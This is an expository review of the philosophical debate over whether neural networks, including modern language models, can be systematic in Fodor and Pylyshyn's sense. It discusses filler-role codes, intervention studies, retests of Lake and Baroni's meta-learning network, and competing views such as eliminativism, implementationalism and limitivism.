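*Systematicity redux* argues that a connectionist theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a symbol system, in which case it is not an alternative to the classical theory.

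The same reasoning applies to inference. A classical system infers "someone introduced Bill to Claire" from I(a, b, c) by replacing a with a variable, which works the same way whoever the people are. A network that has learned to make this inference about one group of people may be unable to make it about another.

Reproducing systematic behaviour isn't enough to answer the argument, because the behaviour also has to be explained. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles the language perfectly, and may even be the most efficient way to do so. But a table could just as easily contain only three of those entries, so it doesn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences.

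Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks that behave systematically. They accepted that a network might implement the mind's symbol system, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) points out, but they thought the network's internal states would then be irrelevant to psychology.

### Do the parts of a vector do anything?

Smolensky agreed that an explanation was needed for networks, and proposed forming codes by multiplying each word's vector with a vector for its role. In a network that does this, the vectors for Ann, Bill, Claire and three roles determine the code for every arrangement of the three people, so a network that can represent one arrangement has everything it needs to represent the others.

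In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published in 1990) object that the parts of such a code have no causal effect. Writing "dogs jump" requires writing "dogs", so a reader can react to that word. In contrast, the vector (2.6, 1.5) is the sum of (2.0, −0.3) for "dogs" and (0.6, 1.8) for "jump", but it is also the sum of (1, 1) and (1.6, 0.5), and of infinitely many other pairs. The next layer receives only the total, so on their view the parts belong to our description of the vector and don't affect what the network does.

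Later interventions make this view hard to maintain. When McCoy and colleagues moved an adjective from the object to the subject in GPT-OSS's activations, the model nearly always moved the word accordingly. An arbitrary way of splitting up the same activations would not have predicted this.

The arithmetic inside a network supports the same conclusion. When a layer multiplies its input by weights,

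W(x + y) = Wx + Wy

so each part makes its own contribution to the result. If a neuron's weights cancel the object's role, its input depends only on the subject. Two people pushing a car also produce a single total force, but nobody concludes that neither of them is pushing.

Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that each edit only replaces one total with another. But consider a network that reserves the first half of its activation for the subject and the second half for the object, which makes the parts as separate as words on a page. If we rotate every activation and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation, each number mixes subject and object, but the network's outputs are exactly the same. If the parts had causal effects before the rotation, it is hard to see why they would have none after it.

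The objection is also a problem for anyone who thinks that only symbol systems can be systematic. If vectors like these have no real parts, GPT-OSS isn't running a classical symbol system, and any systematic abilities it has are a counterexample to that view.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that Smolensky showed only that a network can be systematic. They wanted to know why minds are systematic as a matter of law and couldn't easily have been otherwise. Interventions on GPT-OSS have no bearing on this objection, because it is one trained network, and different training could have given the same architecture different codes. Hadley, a computer scientist, doubted that any connectionist system of the time would have done better than Smolensky's if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis is correct.

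### Symbol systems with gaps

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that symbol systems fail the same test. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his example. A machine has symbols for John, Mary and Jane and for loving, hating and fearing. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reverse of any of them. The meaning of each sentence depends on its parts and their order, yet the machine can represent that John loves Mary without being able to represent that Mary loves John.

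Rules that apply to their own output don't guarantee that a mind able to think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". For example, a grammar that can put "not" in front of any sentence guarantees only that a mind able to think S can also think not-S, not-not-S and so on.

Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that symbol systems are systematic by default. "Put any name in either place" is a simple rule, while Aizawa's machine needs an extra restriction on which name may come first. This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the explanation, because the classical theory now has to assume that minds use simple rules as well as symbols.

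Connectionists can similarly assume that a network with limited capacity and varied training data is more likely to learn a filler-role code than a lookup table. With 1,000 nouns and 50 roles, a lookup table needs 50,000 separate vectors, while a filler-role code needs 1,050 and a way of combining them. Li and Webb's experiments fit this assumption, since their networks developed a general variable for the pattern only when the training data contained enough different words or patterns.

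Aizawa would count both assumptions as patches, added only to fit the facts, and compares such patches to one in ancient astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add an assumption that the circles carrying these two planets stay in line with the Sun. Copernicus needed no such assumption, because in his system both planets orbit inside the Earth's orbit. In a good explanation of systematicity, systematicity should likewise follow from the theory itself.

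Eponon and colleagues extend the comparison to modern AI. They regard written-out reasoning and training on human feedback as patches on an architecture that doesn't guarantee systematicity, and conclude that larger models won't fix the problem. This doesn't follow, because a network can acquire a property in training that its architecture doesn't guarantee, just as a computer that could run Aizawa's program can also run one without gaps.

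### A network trained to compose

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to have met the challenge with a standard transformer. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning from a few examples. Each problem was a miniature language that translates invented words into coloured discs:

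| Words | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| fep | blue |
| kiki | green |
| dax blicket | red, red, red |
| fep blicket | blue, blue, blue |
| kiki blicket | ? |

The answer is three green discs. The network received the examples and the question as one string and had to produce the discs. It was trained on 100,000 such problems. Each language had four colour words and three function words such as "blicket", and all the languages drew on the same eight words and six colours. The network's weights stayed fixed during testing, so it had to infer each new language from the examples in its input.

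In the main test, one function word tripled a colour ("thrice"), another put one colour on both sides of a second ("surround"), and a third swapped the two parts next to it ("after"). The examples showed one colour word only on its own, and the question then combined it with function words. Lake and Baroni described the best version of the network on this test as perfectly systematic. They also gave the task to people, who managed it without any comparable training.

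### Two retests

Goodale and Mascarenhas took that version of the network and changed the questions. Suppose blue is the colour that the examples show only on its own, and the question is

red surround blue after blue thrice

"Red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "blue thrice" means three blues. "After" swaps the two parts, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network had passed Lake and Baroni's own test with "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which differs only in the first word. Goodale and Mascarenhas tried the new question with 4,320 different assignments of words to colours:

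| Network's answer | Examples in the original order | Examples in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46% | 64% |
| Correct on another reading of the question | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong on every reading | 30% | 14% |

On the other reading, "surround" applies to everything that follows it. The examples speak against this, because they use "surround" only between single colours.

Lake had suggested the shuffled condition by email, to check whether the network was failing only because of one particular order of examples. The order evidently matters, but the network still makes many errors when the order varies. The choice of colour also matters, although the colours are interchangeable labels. In the original order, the network got 62% right when green was the colour that appeared only on its own and 16% when yellow was.

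Goodale and Mascarenhas also generated 100 random questions for the same type of language. The network answered 51 of them correctly under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. The 24 mixed cases are the best evidence of unsystematic behaviour, because when a question fails under every assignment, the network may be applying a wrong reading consistently.

They then replaced "thrice" with other numbers of repetitions. In training, every function had produced between two and eight discs, and the network failed outside this range. Its failure at nine is unsurprising, but it also failed when the function repeated a colour once, which only requires copying the colour. It even failed when the examples already contained the answer. A newly trained copy that had seen functions with three and five repetitions, but none with four, couldn't reliably learn a function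 with four repetitions.

Woydt and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that 179 of Lake and Baroni's 200 validation languages combine functions in a way that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which words and colours stand for what. The network could therefore have recognised a familiar combination and only had to work out the labels. When Woydt and colleagues ran each question ten times, accuracy on the three worst languages was 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst, the network treated a word meaning "twice" as if it meant "thrice".

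They tested a different version of the network from the one Goodale and Mascarenhas used. Lake and Baroni built human response patterns into some versions, so some of these mistakes may imitate human ones by design.

Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, defend the general approach by arguing that people aren't perfectly systematic either. They want to judge networks and people by the same empirical standards, and they report that networks trained by meta-learning capture the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that imitating people was never the challenge. They also doubt that people would fail on the new questions, but they didn't test any people. Giving people the same questions would show whether the network's errors are human-like.

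The retests seriously weaken the claim that this network is systematic. But they cover only one small network with a vocabulary of eight invented words, so they don't support Goodale and Mascarenhas's broader conclusion that current networks with generic architectures don't behave systematically. GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but it is a 2023 model and may not represent current networks. Even a perfect score by Lake and Baroni's network would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why its behaviour should be systematic, because Lake and Baroni measured that behaviour without explaining it.

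### Compositional codes without compositional generalization

Other networks have failed similar tests. In a 2020 experiment described by McCoy and colleagues, Kim and Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. When "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in the training data, the networks often made mistakes on sentences where it was an object. This seems to conflict with the evidence that networks build their codes from separate vectors for words and roles, since such a code should extend to "hedgehog" as an object.

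McCoy and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how both findings could be true. word2vec, a program from 2013, stores one vector for each word in a lookup table. Suppose that training has produced these vectors (the numbers are invented):

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) |
| woman | (1, 1) |
| king | (3, 0) |
| queen | (3, 1) |

The vectors are compositional, because king − man + woman = (3, 1), which is the vector for "queen". But word2vec never does this sum. Training adjusted each row separately to fit the contexts in which its word occurred, and the pattern emerged because the contexts are related. If the training text had never contained "queen", its row would still hold its random starting values, such as (−0.4, 0.7). A researcher could calculate from the other three rows where "queen" ought to be, but the program would keep using the random values.

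The tests with withheld pairs can't rule this out for language models, because McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the imitator.

A transformer applies the same weights to "hedgehog" wherever the word occurs, so it is not a simple lookup table. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether their explanation applies to such networks. The network might also encode "hedgehog as object" correctly but fail to use that code in later layers. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a child who knows that a hidden toy still exists but doesn't look for it.

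An intervention could distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher would fit the filler-role formula to all the other words, use it to calculate the vector for "hedgehog as object", and insert that vector into the network. If the network then translated the sentence correctly, its early layers must not have produced the code. If the translation was still wrong, either the later layers can't use the code or the formula is wrong for this pair. The same experiment on Lake and Baroni's network could show whether its failures come from missing codes.

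Test scores are also hard to interpret unless it is clear what the test requires. Vegner and colleagues use three levels that Hadley proposed in 1994:

- Weak systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of words in places where each word has occurred before.
- Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences inside other sentences.
- Strong systematicity is the ability to handle words in places where they have never occurred.

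The hedgehog test requires strong systematicity, but one split of SCAN may not. SCAN is a set of artificial commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice". Vegner and colleagues suspect that even a tiny training sample from this split contains nearly every word in every position. If so, a high score on it would be evidence only of weak systematicity.

### Do networks replace, implement or approach symbols?

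Eliminativism is the view that theories of thinking can do without symbols. McCoy and colleagues trace it to Rumelhart, Hinton and McClelland (1986), and quote a later paper in which McClelland and others call symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". The success of language models seems to support this view, because nobody built symbols into them. But the codes in GPT-OSS count against it, since a formula with separate words and roles predicted how the model would respond to edits.

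This evidence comes only from tasks that a short symbolic program could do perfectly. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that most ordinary language tasks are only partly systematic, and that networks outperform every known symbolic program on them. An eliminativist could accept the results for the six tasks and predict that such codes matter much less elsewhere.

Implementationalism holds that a network can match a symbol system only by running one internally. Its defenders include Fodor, Pylyshyn and the psychologist Gary Marcus. McCoy and colleagues reject it because their edits to GPT-OSS succeeded only 90.3% of the time on average, whereas a true symbol system would respond correctly to every exchange of symbols. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had to choose the roles and estimate the vectors, and errors in either could make an edit fail. Editing an ordinary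 program's memory at slightly wrong addresses would also cause failures, even though the program manipulates symbols exactly.

McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. McCoy and colleagues don't specify the limit, which could be unlimited training, unlimited size, perfect numerical precision or the absence of noise. They also suggest that departures from exact symbols might help a network combine rules with the fuzzier statistical patterns of language. But limitivism implies that networks get closer to symbol systems as they near the limit, and experiments on one finished model can't show that trend.

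Griffiths and colleagues try to divide the question using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses. Explaining bird flight similarly requires both the principles of lift and the workings of feathers and muscles. Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbols belong to the computational level, because people and networks both learn from language, mathematics and code. They suggest that networks may better explain the algorithmic level.

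They added that a case for symbols at the algorithmic level would need new kinds of evidence, such as a better understanding of how networks work inside. McCoy, who co-wrote that article, has since provided some of that evidence. If GPT-OSS uses filler-role codes to produce its answers, something like symbols is part of both its algorithm and the problem it solves.

These results don't transfer directly to people. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner needs 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. McCoy and colleagues conclude that symbolic structure can emerge from learning, but accept that learning from as little data as a child gets might require some innate symbolic machinery.

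### Only correlations?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) that there is little to discover inside a network, because people designed and built these systems and so already know their structure, their purpose and the function they approximate. Nobody can predict everything a network does, but the same is true of pendulums and databases, so they see no reason to call networks mysterious. They regard networks as statistical models that can only provide correlations.

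Sceptics are right that networks contain no hidden ingredient, and right to doubt some supposed discoveries, such as sparse autoencoder components that look just as meaningful in random networks. But a description of a network's purpose and arithmetic omits Marr's algorithmic level, the procedure the network uses to get from input to output. Wu and colleagues trained a network to follow chains of variable assignments. Its design, data and objective stayed the same throughout training, so describing them would not show when the network changed methods, or that it also kept the old one.

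Whether the claim about correlations is true depends on what "correlation" means. In the usual sense, neither input of XOR correlates with the output, yet a small network can compute XOR perfectly. If any dependence of outputs on inputs counts as a correlation, the claim is true of every network, but it is also true of a pocket calculator, and it doesn't distinguish a system that adds from one that has memorised sums.

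### Networks as noisy systems with many parts

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a similar theory of neural networks, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict averages over a whole network and its training, such as how the error falls as the network grows, rather than bound the worst case. They say networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are hidden, since researchers can record every weight and activation. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology.

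*Introducing PIRAMID* (2026), from the AI safety organisation PrincInt (Principles of Intelligence), applies this approach to interpretability. It starts from the premise that chance affects a trained network through its initial weights, its data, the training method and the tools used to measure it. Anyone who interprets the network has to treat some of its structure as signal and the rest as noise, and PrincInt wants a theory that justifies the choice. Its researchers plan to test such a theory on artificial data whose true structure they know. The programme had only begun in 2026, so it has no results yet about logic or symbols.

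A calculation suggests how the approach could support limitivism. Suppose each of n neurons carries the same yes-or-no value as +1 or −1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. One neuron alone reveals little about the value. If a later layer averages all n, the signal stays at +1 or −1 while the noise's standard deviation falls to 5/√n. The sign of the average is then wrong about 16% of the time with 25 neurons, 2.3% with 100 and 0.003% with 400. As n grows, the average behaves more like a discrete symbol but never exactly becomes one. In a real network, much of the noise is interference from other concepts, which may not be independent, so the errors could shrink more slowly.

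Learning mechanics might also provide the kind of law that Fodor and McLaughlin asked for. Statistical mechanics explains why the molecules of a gas never all gather in one corner in practice, even though the definition of a gas doesn't rule this out. A theory of training might similarly show that almost every network of a certain kind becomes systematic when trained on sufficiently varied data. That would explain why networks with gaps in their systematicity are rare but still possible.

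No such theory exists yet, and the analogy may fail. *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a guide for participants in a research event, warns that physical concepts such as universality and locality may not carry over cleanly to AI systems. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down for many small or specially constructed networks, including some of those in which researchers have found the clearest logical structure.

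### Observations that would separate the views

The views make different predictions, although some of them are compatible:

| View | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Symbols are dispensable (eliminativism) | Networks handle new combinations reliably although no formula with separable parts fits their activations. |
| Networks must implement symbols (implementationalism) | Every network that handles new combinations has such codes, and better choices of roles and vectors bring the success of edits to 100%. |
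| Networks approach symbols (limitivism) | The codes become steadily more exact with size or training, and the remaining deviations predict the network's mistakes. |
| Symbols describe the problem, networks the process | Networks with very different internal codes develop the same rule-like behaviour, but only when their training data come from symbolic systems such as language or code. |
| Networks yield only correlations | Similarity to the training examples predicts a network's answers to new inputs better than any proposed algorithm does. |
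| Statistical physics gives the right level of description | A few averages, measured early in training, predict which networks will become systematic and when. |

Limitivism's prediction would be among the easiest to test. The Pythia models come in many sizes, with copies saved throughout training, so researchers could fit the same filler-role formula to each copy and repeat the same edits. If success rates levelled off at 90% as the models grew, and better choices of roles and vectors didn't raise them, that would count against limitivism. A steady rise towards 100% would fit both limitivism and implementationalism. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether the edits that still fail involve the same words and roles that the unedited model gets wrong.
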